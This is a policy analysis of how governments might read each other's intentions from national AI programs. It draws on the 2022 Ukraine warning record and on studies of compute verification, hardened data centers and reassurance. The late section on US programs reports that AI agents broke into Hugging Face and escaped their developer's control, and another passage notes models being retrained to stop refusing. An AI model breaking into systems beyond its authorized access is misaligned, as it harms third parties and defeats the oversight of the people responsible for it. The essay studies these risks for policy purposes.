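Different starting estimates may also have divided the allies. Suppose that stocks of blood and national guard units would appear before 60 percent of invasions, but in only 10 percent of build-ups meant as threats. An observer who began by putting the chance of invasion at 30 percent should raise it to 72 percent. One who began at 5 percent, because an invasion looked so foolish, should raise it only to 24 percent. The second observer would still expect no invasion, but should prepare for one.

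French intelligence assumed, as in the Israeli conception of 1973, that the other side would not start a war it could not win. It was right that conquering Ukraine would bring Russia extremely heavy losses, but Putin's decision depended on the losses he expected.

### Forecasts of a short war

The governments that predicted the invasion were badly wrong about how it would go. According to press accounts, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale attack. Russian troops never took the city, and by early April they had left northern Ukraine. Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight.

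American analysts had counted the Russian units fairly well but did much worse at judging how they would perform, which depended on supply, training, leadership and the resistance they met. In 2022 Washington understood Russia's plan better than its forces, although the usual argument for planning against capabilities is that an observer can see forces but not plans. Grabo had warned that analysts could misjudge forces in this way, because morale and leadership do not appear in a count of divisions, and analysts often assume that supplies have moved forward with the troops.

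Overestimating Russian strength may have made the American forecast easier to believe, because an invasion that seemed likely to succeed in days also seemed like something a calculating leader might order. The French judged the difficulty more accurately and were less willing to expect an attack.

Russia's posture contained evidence of what Moscow expected. Russia spread a fairly small force over several fronts and had not mobilized its reserves, and captured documents later suggested that it had allowed about ten days for the main operation. The small force was equally consistent with a plan to invade against little resistance and with no plan to invade, but before February 24 many observers took it as a sign that Russia would not invade.

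## Features of an AI program that could reveal a state's aims

In 2022, blood stocks and painted vehicles were useful evidence because an army that only wanted to frighten Ukraine had little need for them. Fewer features of an AI program distinguish one aim from another in this way. A government can use the same model to help hospitals read scans and, at the same time, to help army medics decide whom to treat first.

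*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines this problem for foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who wrote it while working at OpenAI, which builds such models, argues that states will want them throughout their economies and that they will also strengthen armed forces. He draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who think a technology is hardest to monitor when its civilian and military uses look alike and both sectors depend on it heavily. Inspectors who check the civilian uses may then discover military weaknesses, which gives even a peaceful state a reason to keep them out.

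A model's inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, and Hickey thinks only computing power offers a promising way to tell civilian programs from military ones. Converting a civilian model to military use may reveal more. An army has to connect the model to its weapons, test it in military conditions and make it compatible with older systems. The longer this takes, the easier it is to tell the two kinds of program apart. An observer should therefore study the organizations, buildings and rules around a model, which are an AI program's closest equivalent to a force posture.

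Two governments with equally good AI models could have different aims. A defensive government wants economic growth and enough military AI to stop others from coercing it. A government seeking dominance wants a lead large enough to dictate terms to its rivals. The table compares what each would probably do, and its last column gives rough estimates of how long a government would need to switch from the defensive pattern to the dominance-seeking one.

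| Feature | Defensive government | Dominance-seeking government | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the program | Several ministries and companies, answerable to a legislature or courts | A small group that reports to the leader or the military | Weeks to years |
| Division of computing power | Mostly public and commercial services | A growing share for weapons work and for AI that improves AI | Hours to weeks |
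| Secrecy | Hides weapons details and security weaknesses | Also hides how capable its best models are | Days |
| Siting and hardening | Protects essential services | Protects its largest training site | Years |
| Military procurement and training | Air defense, cyber defense, supply | Also tools for disarming a rival, with practice in using them first | Months to years, less for cyberattacks |
| Written rules of use | Limits that an independent body can enforce | Similar limits with secret exceptions | A day for an order, months for a law |
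| Outsiders' access | Inspectors choose what to see | Visits to selected sites | A day |

### Control, computing power and secrecy

Laws, budgets and senior appointments show who officially runs a program, though they may not show who makes the decisions. A leader can easily name a civilian to head a program that generals actually control. Giving a court or legislature the power to stop the program is riskier for a government that plans to use AI against its rivals, because the court or legislature might do so. Outsiders can check whether that power has ever been used.

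How a government divides its computing power would be very good evidence of its aims if outsiders could see it. A large shift toward research done by AI systems would be worrying, because a small lead might then grow quickly. But a defensive government that feared falling behind might make the same shift. Data centers also look much the same from outside, whatever their chips are used for.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could tell what a chip is doing from signs such as its power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to hide the work. They would track chips through the supply chain, because secret data centers may be hard to find and many small sites can train a model together. Data centers could also keep records of what their chips do, and inspectors could check the records by rerunning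 some of the work on computers both sides trust.

Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a data center's computing time. A data center with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 90 percent of them, the other 10 percent could still hide the equivalent of 10,000 chips running all month. A government can easily publish false figures, but if it accepted thorough checks, it could no longer use its chips for secret work.

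A government would keep secrets whether its aims were aggressive or defensive, since even a defensive one must protect its models from thieves. Outsiders may notice when secrecy begins. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the two countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but he could not have inferred from the missing articles how they would use it. A program that is secret from the start leaves no such gap. A government can also easily fake openness by publishing old methods and holding back new ones, although it cannot take back a model once it has released the files.

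### Military use, rules and access

Military purchases are informative about a state's aims when a system has few uses except attack. AI that helps mechanics repair aircraft is consistent with any aim. AI that tracks all of a rival's mobile missile launchers at once would help to destroy them in a first strike, but a government that feared war might also want it in case war came. Governments publish many contracts and let outsiders watch some exercises, but they classify the most worrying systems.

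A government that does not connect AI to its weapons or train its troops to use it gives up a military ability, so this kind of restraint is hard to fake. Restraint in cyberattacks is easier to fake because operators can rehearse on a copy of the target's network, where no satellite can see them, and may need only days to prepare.

An AI program's written rules of use are the counterpart of military doctrine. They include orders to the armed forces and model specifications, which set out how a developer wants its model to behave. Public rules are easy to read but also easy to fake. Outsiders can test only the versions of a model they can reach, and a military may use another version with fewer limits. Evidence that the rules had stopped officials from doing something they wanted to do would be a better guide to the state's aims than the text of the rules.

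Access for outsiders may be the most valuable of the seven features, because it makes the others harder to fake. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately, to count chips and set up cameras. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective in checking many kinds of claim. A government can easily fake access if it chooses the sites, but this is harder if inspectors choose them at short notice. It can expel inspectors in a day, but its rivals would take the expulsion as a warning. Refusing to admit inspectors at all is weaker evidence of hostility, since a defensive government may fear that they will steal its models or identify targets for an attack.

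### A buried data center

A government can protect a data center by placing it far from its borders, surrounding it with air defenses or burying it. Satellites can photograph the excavation, power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't show what the chips will be used for. A state has good reason to bury a large data center whether it fears sabotage or seeks dominance, so burial doesn't distinguish the two aims, although it is so slow and expensive that it may look like a costly signal.

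The fear is reasonable, because prominent Americans, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, have publicly discussed such sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state trying to gain a monopoly of power through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. If that failed, they might openly attack cooling systems or power plants with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers.

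Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a data center would be a poor defense. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool the chips or to add many more later, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Even rumors of such hardening might convince rivals that a bid for dominance had begun. They therefore favor formal understandings not to harden data centers, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses.

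Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would carry out such attacks. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI program, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they accept that either might take the risk if it thought the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, so a government may want a bunker even if it thinks sabotage is only possible.

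Threats of sabotage also make a buried data center weaker evidence that a state seeks dominance. Suppose that 20 of 100 rival states seek dominance and 80 are defensive, and that 12 of the 20 would bury and classify their main data center whether or not anyone threatened sabotage. Without such threats, perhaps 4 of the 80 would do the same, so an observer who discovered a buried center should raise the chance that its owner seeks dominance from 20 percent to 75 percent. If other states openly threatened sabotage, 32 of the 80 might bury theirs, and the observer should raise the estimate only to 27 percent.

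Knowing what the bunker protects would help reveal the government's aims. A defensive government would want to keep hospitals, power grids and air defenses running after an attack, which should take far fewer chips than training the most advanced models. A bunker for the largest training site would be more worrying, although a defensive government might also fear that losing this site would leave it permanently behind. But burying the main site would delay it by years, which suggests a defensive aim, because a government in a hurry to get ahead might build above ground and rely on speed.

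Hardening data centers may even make a crisis safer, because a government whose AI systems can survive an attack has less reason to use them early. Schelling favored putting missiles in submarines for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer data centers to be vulnerable because they want to discourage bids for dominance. Their argument is stronger than Schelling's if the protected systems could disarm a rival, but weaker if the systems could only help a state resist or retaliate.

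### Four kinds of cost applied to AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from the Georgetown University research center CSET, took the four kinds of cost that Quek tested in his experiment on threats and applied them to AI. The table gives some of the study's examples, but the judgments in the last column are not from the study.

| Kind of cost | Examples in AI | Would a dominance-seeking government pay it too? |
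|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public promises to test models, votes in international bodies | Yes, if it expects no serious punishment for breaking its word |
| Sunk | Licensing of algorithms, large testing facilities | Probably, since it also needs models that work |
| Installment | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centers | Less willingly, because the checks could expose secret work |
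| Reducible | Models whose workings people can interpret, commitments to help develop AI investment standards | Probably, since it also wants to understand its models |

Accounting for chips is the best evidence of peaceful aims in the table because it would take away the chance to train a model secretly, which a dominance-seeking government would value more than a defensive government would. Its yearly cost is not what makes it good evidence. Testing facilities cost a great deal but are weaker evidence, because they are useful to both kinds of government.

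CSET examined signals about military AI and "democratic AI" (AI policy that includes commitments to human rights and privacy), and signals from companies that release language models. It found that signals can harm the sender in ways it did not intend. When the United States promotes democratic AI, for example, it risks offending partners who do not share its principles and being accused of hypocrisy. A democratic AI policy is also weak evidence of a state's aims abroad, because a state can protect its citizens' privacy while planning to coerce its neighbors.

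The study also warns that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. It recommends that officials practice signaling in exercises and discussions with allies and competitors, because a rival may not understand what a gesture is supposed to mean.

### Reassurance when AI might bring dominance

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made it far stronger than them. They consider the extreme case of a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a state get its way in every field indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible, but a rival might believe it will and attack first to prevent it.

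Two problems may make it hard for the United States to reassure other states. The power-shift problem is that its behavior today may be a poor guide to how it would behave once other states could no longer restrain it. Penalties that seem large now might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. The type-shift problem is that a government that is truly restrained today may become aggressive later, because new leaders take over or because the current ones change their minds once dominance is within reach.

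Both problems resemble difficulties that Yoder and Jervis described for rising powers and changing governments. AI could make them worse if it caused a much larger and faster shift in power than states have experienced before.

Sunk costs fail as signals of restraint in their model because an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in such a war, and dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so rivals learn nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since a government must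 bear them whatever it does later.

The result depends on the assumption that making the sacrifice leaves the government just as able to dominate. In the earlier example, withdrawing bridging units was informative because it removed an attack option that only an aggressor valued.

Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising, because a government could face the penalty only if it used its advantage against others. With a penalty above 50, even an aggressive government would hold back. Both kinds would then promise restraint, so rivals still could not tell which kind they faced, but they would be safe from either. A penalty that large is hard to create, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have no way to punish a dominant United States.

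A numerical example also illustrates the type-shift problem. Suppose the rival would lose 10 units of value in a preventive war and 200 under American domination. Even if it believes that the present American government is restrained, it does better to attack if it sees more than a 5 percent chance of that government turning aggressive. If the war might become nuclear and the rival's loss from it would be 100, the threshold rises to 50 percent, so two nuclear powers have more reason to wait.

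Patell and Guest think the real situation would probably be easier than their hardest case, because rivals would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would get one, and whether the United States would use it against them. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30 percent chance that it would then use it to dominate. The combined chance is 6 percent, just above the 5 percent threshold. If American restraint lowers the 30 percent figure to 15, the combined chance falls to 3 percent, and the rival is better off waiting. Reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

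### Laws and offices that could restrain a government

For the near term, Patell and Guest propose combining several measures because none would be enough alone. The United States could appoint officials whose careers show respect for other countries' sovereignty. It could write sovereignty into model specifications, audit their use, limit access to models without these restrictions, and change the specifications through a public process.

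They also suggest changing the rules for Special Access Programs, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive weapons and technologies. The secretary of defense can currently waive normal reporting and brief only a few members of Congress and their staff. The proposal would end these waivers for weapons that AI helped create, and have the department declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They acknowledge the risk that rivals might take the new rules as a hint that such weapons were coming.

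Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the requirement would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack using AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Patell and Guest would also tighten the rules on covert action, because the existing exceptions might let a president keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

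These measures would take longer to undo than a promise or a model specification, and officials would have to break or change the law before using the weapons freely. But a rival would see only part of the effect. It could read a law requiring secret reports to Congress but not the reports themselves, so it would still have to trust legislators to object.

### Commitments that remove an option

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to dominate its rivals by force. The United States could build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that have them but refuse to use them. If the guarantee held, it would solve the type-shift problem, because a later, more aggressive government could not dominate rivals by force either.

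Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee. Users can often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's files can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Rivals would have to verify the known models and confirm that no secret ones existed. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them, or help create a successor without its restrictions.

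Their more speculative proposals would put the limits outside the model. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disabled itself if it entered a rival's airspace. Automatic degradation would shut down important American assets, such as military data centers, if sensors detected an American first strike.

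Each proposal has obvious weaknesses. A powerful United States might seize the chips back from the host, and an enemy might trick the sensors into shutting down American data centers. Active shields would reassure nobody if the United States also kept large numbers of ordinary weapons. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and are not sure it should.

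### Where the comparison with armies fails

The comparison with military posture is weakest for computing power. In the earlier example, an army that scrapped its bridges would need months or more to replace them. A data center used to answer customers' questions in the morning might be used to analyze military targets by the afternoon, so its present use is not good evidence of what its government will do next month.

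Hardware could slow some of these changes. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in small groups (of 128, for example), with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers questions in text, but they could not efficiently train a large model across many groups. Inspectors would have to watch for anyone adding faster links. The limits would not stop a government from using an existing model for war.

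Models are also much easier to copy than tanks. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces worked partly because inspectors could count weapons and see them destroyed, but a government that deleted a model in front of inspectors could keep a copy on a few disks. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same programs and disagree about which was ahead.

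Companies lead much of AI development, and CSET points out that their interests may differ from those of their home state. A company may build a very large data center because it expects customers, or keep a model secret from its competitors. Neither decision is good evidence of the government's aims unless the government ordered or paid for it. But a government can later buy a company's models or take closer control of the company, so rival states cannot ignore what the company builds.

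Observers may assume closer ties between a company and a government than exist. AlphaGo, a program from the British-based company DeepMind, beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers then repeatedly connected DeepMind's work with American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. The connection had some basis, because DeepMind belonged to Google's American parent company, but a victory at Go was very poor evidence of the US government's intentions.

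## What can be read from the Chinese and American AI programs

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The answer matters most to those who expect whoever builds AGI first to dominate the rest. But evidence that China wants AGI is only weak evidence that it wants dominance, because Beijing might want AGI for economic growth or out of fear that the United States will get it.

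### Does Beijing want AGI?

The case that Beijing is pursuing general AI rests mainly on official documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal to a 2017 national AI plan, which listed theories of general AI as a research topic. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. The city published measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths" toward it, and Shanghai announced its own program in April 2025. That month, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. In August, the government issued its "AI+" plan, which set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

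Some of these documents support the conclusion better than others. The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in an important 2018 speech, and it treats his 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement. The passages it quotes from the "AI+" plan concern large models and software agents, which a government could want without aiming at AGI.

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. The Politburo first used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, the party's main newspaper then explained the term by contrasting specialized AI with systems that can do many tasks. Hannas, Chang and colleagues had already examined hundreds of Chinese documents for *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), and they similarly thought the term referred to a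 search for more broadly capable AI, which might or might not equal human intelligence. The term's presence in an institute's name is therefore weak evidence that its sponsors want AGI in the American sense.

Early in 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. The Skeptic's evidence was mostly about money and chips. China's industry ministry had made general AI a funding priority, but the projects it described would have data centers with just 1,024 chips, about a hundredth of the number in the largest American clusters. China had added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered across many small sites, and some stood idle. Regulators had also made Baidu, a large internet company, wait months for permission to release its chatbot publicly.

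The Believer answered that several company founders openly sought AGI and that the Bank of China had promised a trillion yuan for AI over five years. The Skeptic replied that the pledge came to about $28 billion a year, spread across chips, robots, new materials and many other areas. The founders' ambitions are also weak evidence of what the government wants.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, looks at what Beijing subsidizes and what Chinese companies sell. In April he told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming at AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing to make models cheaper to run, win users worldwide, and put the models into cars, phones and robots.

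Not all of this counts against an AGI program. American export controls limit Chinese developers' supply of chips, so they would need efficient models whatever Beijing wanted. Spending on robots is ambiguous too. American Affairs notes that some Chinese researchers consider robots and self-driving cars a better path to AGI than ever-larger language models.

Beijing's policy on imported chips is more informative. After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, an advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could, while one preparing for a longer contest might accept the delay to avoid depending on American suppliers. The limits therefore suggest that Beijing is not in a hurry, though it may still be interested in AGI.

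Some invented figures show how the documents and the scattered chips combine. An observer starts with a 50 percent estimate that Beijing seeks AGI. If 90 percent of governments with that aim would create institutes and local programs for general AI, compared with 60 percent of governments without it, the programs raise the estimate to 60 percent. If only 30 percent of AGI-seeking governments would leave their chips scattered, compared with 90 percent of the others, the scattered chips then lower the estimate to 33 percent. But an AGI-seeking government might hide its largest cluster. If that possibility raises the share of such governments whose chips would appear scattered from 30 to 60 percent, the estimate falls only to 50 percent.

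ChinaTalk said it would change its view if the government or major investors concentrated resources while also changing their tone in public. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a middle position in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers as it does Silicon Valley, and may never.

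### A watch list for Chinese AI

Hannas and colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research center, tried to build a warning system for Chinese progress toward general AI and published their design in July 2022. They compiled a database of Chinese institutions and scientists and planned to search it regularly, along with research papers and news in Chinese and English, for 100 to 200 keywords.

They also listed about 30 general indicators, including larger budgets, concentrations of computing power, "expansion of physical plant," the disappearance of well-known researchers, and increased breeding of monkeys for research. Some of these would be unusual enough to deserve attention. Others, such as better algorithms and research on AI safety, would appear in any country with an active AI industry. Like the KGB's catalogue of 1984, the list omits how often each sign normally appears.

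Hannas and colleagues describe one early success and one failure. An earlier survey of AGI projects had dropped Xiamen University from its list. In 2021 they found that the university had a new AI institute, that its researchers had written 93 papers with people at the internet company Tencent, and that some of its professors were discussing AGI. They found no active AGI project but called this probably "a distinction without a difference." Whether such a project exists does matter for inferring China's intentions, since a large AI department without one would also write papers with Tencent.

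They failed to notice Wuhan until Huawei, a government research institute and a local development zone had announced plans for a general AI platform there. They had missed the opening of a large AI computing center in the city in May 2021. They had also seen two unusually large brain-research grants to scientists there but left them out of their totals as outliers, though Grabo would have given such outliers extra weight. One of the grants was worth $10.2 million, nearly 90 times the average.

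### A military complex near Beijing

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a very large military complex southwest of Beijing. Satellite pictures showed deep excavations, and American officials believed the site would be a wartime command center. The claim that it may hide an AI project is an inference from construction alone. A command center would also have secrecy, guards and deep foundations, so these are weak evidence that the site is for AI.

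Electricity would be better evidence than excavation. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. If one in 50 such complexes contains a large AI cluster, excavation leaves the probability that a given complex has one at 2 percent, because every complex is excavated. If new power lines and cooling plants of the right size would appear at 80 percent of the sites with clusters and 5 percent of the others, finding them would raise that probability to about 25 percent.

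### What the Chinese military asks companies to build

The Chinese military advertises many of its smaller projects to companies. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, February 2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large share of them. The report covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

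The Chinese military wanted AI for almost every task in these fields. It asked for systems to predict unrest from news and social media, combine reports from many sensors, make and detect fake videos, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Many requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. The military also wants software to help its officers make decisions, partly because it doubts their judgment.

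This is good evidence that the Chinese military is preparing for a possible war with the United States. It is weaker evidence of whether China plans to start one, because its navy would need to find American ships whether it hoped to invade Taiwan or to stop an attack on its own coast. The German battle fleet before 1914 was ambiguous in the same way. None of these requests is good evidence that Beijing seeks AGI, because much narrower systems could do the work.

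A request also does not show that anyone built the system, that it worked, or that soldiers use it. Many of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so Probasco and colleagues think the military was often just experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons. The collection contains no classified documents, and the military probably published these requests partly to reach companies outside its usual suppliers, so the requests give a distorted picture of its spending. They are no longer online, and the report does not cite them individually, so its findings are hard to check.

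CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) lists a separate study of 2,857 contract awards from the same two years. An award is better evidence than a request because the military has chosen a supplier and committed money, but it does not show that the system reached a unit.

### How the American program might look from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who applied the Jamestown Foundation's method to American documents would find plenty of evidence that Washington wants AGI. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. But the commission can only advise Congress, and it offered little evidence that China was in such a race.

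The president's statements carry more authority. Donald Trump told reporters in July 2026 that America's goal must be "to dominate the future," including in AI, and that whoever won the race was "probably going to win, period," according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026). VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, reported that at a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. He also said there that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful." A Chinese reader could take the talk of dominance as a plan to coerce China or as a boast about American industry.

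On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an American military AI strategy based on the view that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*. A government would want such a policy whether it sought dominance or feared falling behind China.

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These companies build many of the most advanced American models, so the contracts show that the military has access to such models. The contracts are weak evidence of American aims, because almost any modern military would want the best models its country produces.

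A dispute over one of the contracts was more informative. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth moved to have the company labeled a supply-chain risk. A Chinese observer could reasonably conclude that a company's rules might not restrain the American military for long. But the department may only have wanted to keep a supplier from deciding how the military operates, and a government with defensive aims would want that too.

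The giant computing clusters that private companies are building in the United States are better evidence of the companies' aims than of Washington's, because the companies are paying for them. According to Brookings, four American companies that are building them announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The absence of such clusters from China persuaded ChinaTalk's Skeptic that China is not racing to AGI. By that test, the United States is racing, so its use of computing power might seem more alarming than its contracts.

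Some readers in China may not make this distinction. An article on China-US Focus, a website run from Hong Kong, presents American policy since 2019 as one continuous strategy for leadership in AGI. It describes Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build huge data centers, as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order. But Joe Biden signed that order a week before Donald Trump and the companies announced Stargate, and the 2019 order that the article cites does not mention AGI. The article treats separate decisions by different people as a single long-term plan, much as the Jamestown Foundation may have done with Chinese documents.

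Export controls gave Chinese observers another reason for suspicion. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that important members of the administration grew more concerned about AGI after that release. The controls can look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China permanently behind, but the United States might also have imposed them if it had feared only Chinese military AI.

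American companies also slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its latest models because of further incidents, the Associated Press reported. These pauses delayed the company's work, but they are weak evidence of American restraint toward China. OpenAI had lost control of some of its own agents, which gave it reason to pause regardless of what its government wanted, and it can resume quickly. The pauses do count slightly against the idea that Washington is pushing the companies toward AGI regardless of the risks, since a government doing that would probably have objected.

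### An incident channel and an unwritten understanding

Trump and Xi met in the United States in late September 2026. Their governments agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA. The US government called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that the two sides might notify each other when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other.

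Either government can agree to talks without giving up much, so its agreement reveals little about its aims. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Beijing university, carries a commentary describing China as repeatedly open to dialogue on AI safety, but China would say the same if it hoped to slow the Americans down while it caught up.

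How each government uses the channel could be better evidence of its intentions. Reporting an incident that the other side has already noticed gives away almost nothing. If Beijing told Washington about a failure that no outsider had seen, it would expose a weakness and perhaps part of a secret program. A government planning to rely on that program in a war would be reluctant to make such a report.

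In November Trump and Xi met again, in China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government mentioned this in a written statement after the talks. Bessent's account is evidence that the subject came up and that Washington wanted people to know it had. Without a text, nobody can say whether "involved" means that an officer approves each target or only switches the system on. In November 2024 Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement, published by the White House, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

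An observer can compare the understanding with what the two militaries buy and practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. The decision software in the Chinese requests is compatible with the understanding because it is meant to advise officers. But if either military held an exercise that gave officers using such software only seconds to approve a long list of targets, the understanding would mean little in practice.

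### What evidence would justify an attack?

In a report CNAS published on August 27, 2026, Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect China and the United States. He recommends that Washington track the inputs to AGI and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants an exercise to test "when and how" the United States might intervene to stop China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes passages on sabotage, cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. Stokes wants the government to consider that option and its risks in advance, although the headline makes his report sound like a call for bombing.

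Stokes discussed the question of evidence further at an online event in early September. The South China Morning Post paraphrased him as saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. In remarks the newspaper quoted directly, he said that thinking through the particulars would help policymakers "work backwards" from the nature of the technology, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons.

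Deciding in advance what would count as evidence is good practice, because leaders in a crisis may seize on whatever supports a decision they have already made. But an attack on a nuclear power would require a lot of evidence. Suppose American leaders put the chance that China is close to AGI at 5 percent and would not consider an attack below 90 percent. They would need evidence that is about 171 times as likely to appear if China is close as if it is not. Three independent pieces of evidence, each six times as likely to appear if China is close, would be enough. But new power lines, missing researchers and a buried data center might not be independent, since all three could follow from one decision to protect an ordinary program.

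China being close to AGI would not be sufficient grounds for an attack either. Suppose that leaders are 90 percent confident that China is close, that China would use AGI to dominate others in 30 percent of such cases, and that bombing would stop it half the time. Only about one attack in seven would prevent Chinese domination, and any of them might start a nuclear war. CNAS itself notes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that its arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. William Hartung, an arms analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post, said that striking data centers over how China might use them in future would be the height of recklessness.

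Chinese readers noticed the discussion. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, stressed Stokes's past work in the White House and the think tank's ties to former officials, and warned that such ideas could become official policy. It also quoted his remark about working backward "from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. The fuller quotation in the South China Morning Post shows that he was describing how officials once reasoned about nuclear weapons.

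The commentary overstated how closely the report reflected American policy, but the concern it raised was reasonable. Iran had already hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf with missiles, and a former White House official was now discussing strikes on Chinese ones. Such talk gives a government reason to bury or hide its data centers even if it wants AI only for its factories and hospitals. American analysts might then mistake the hidden sites for a secret AGI project.
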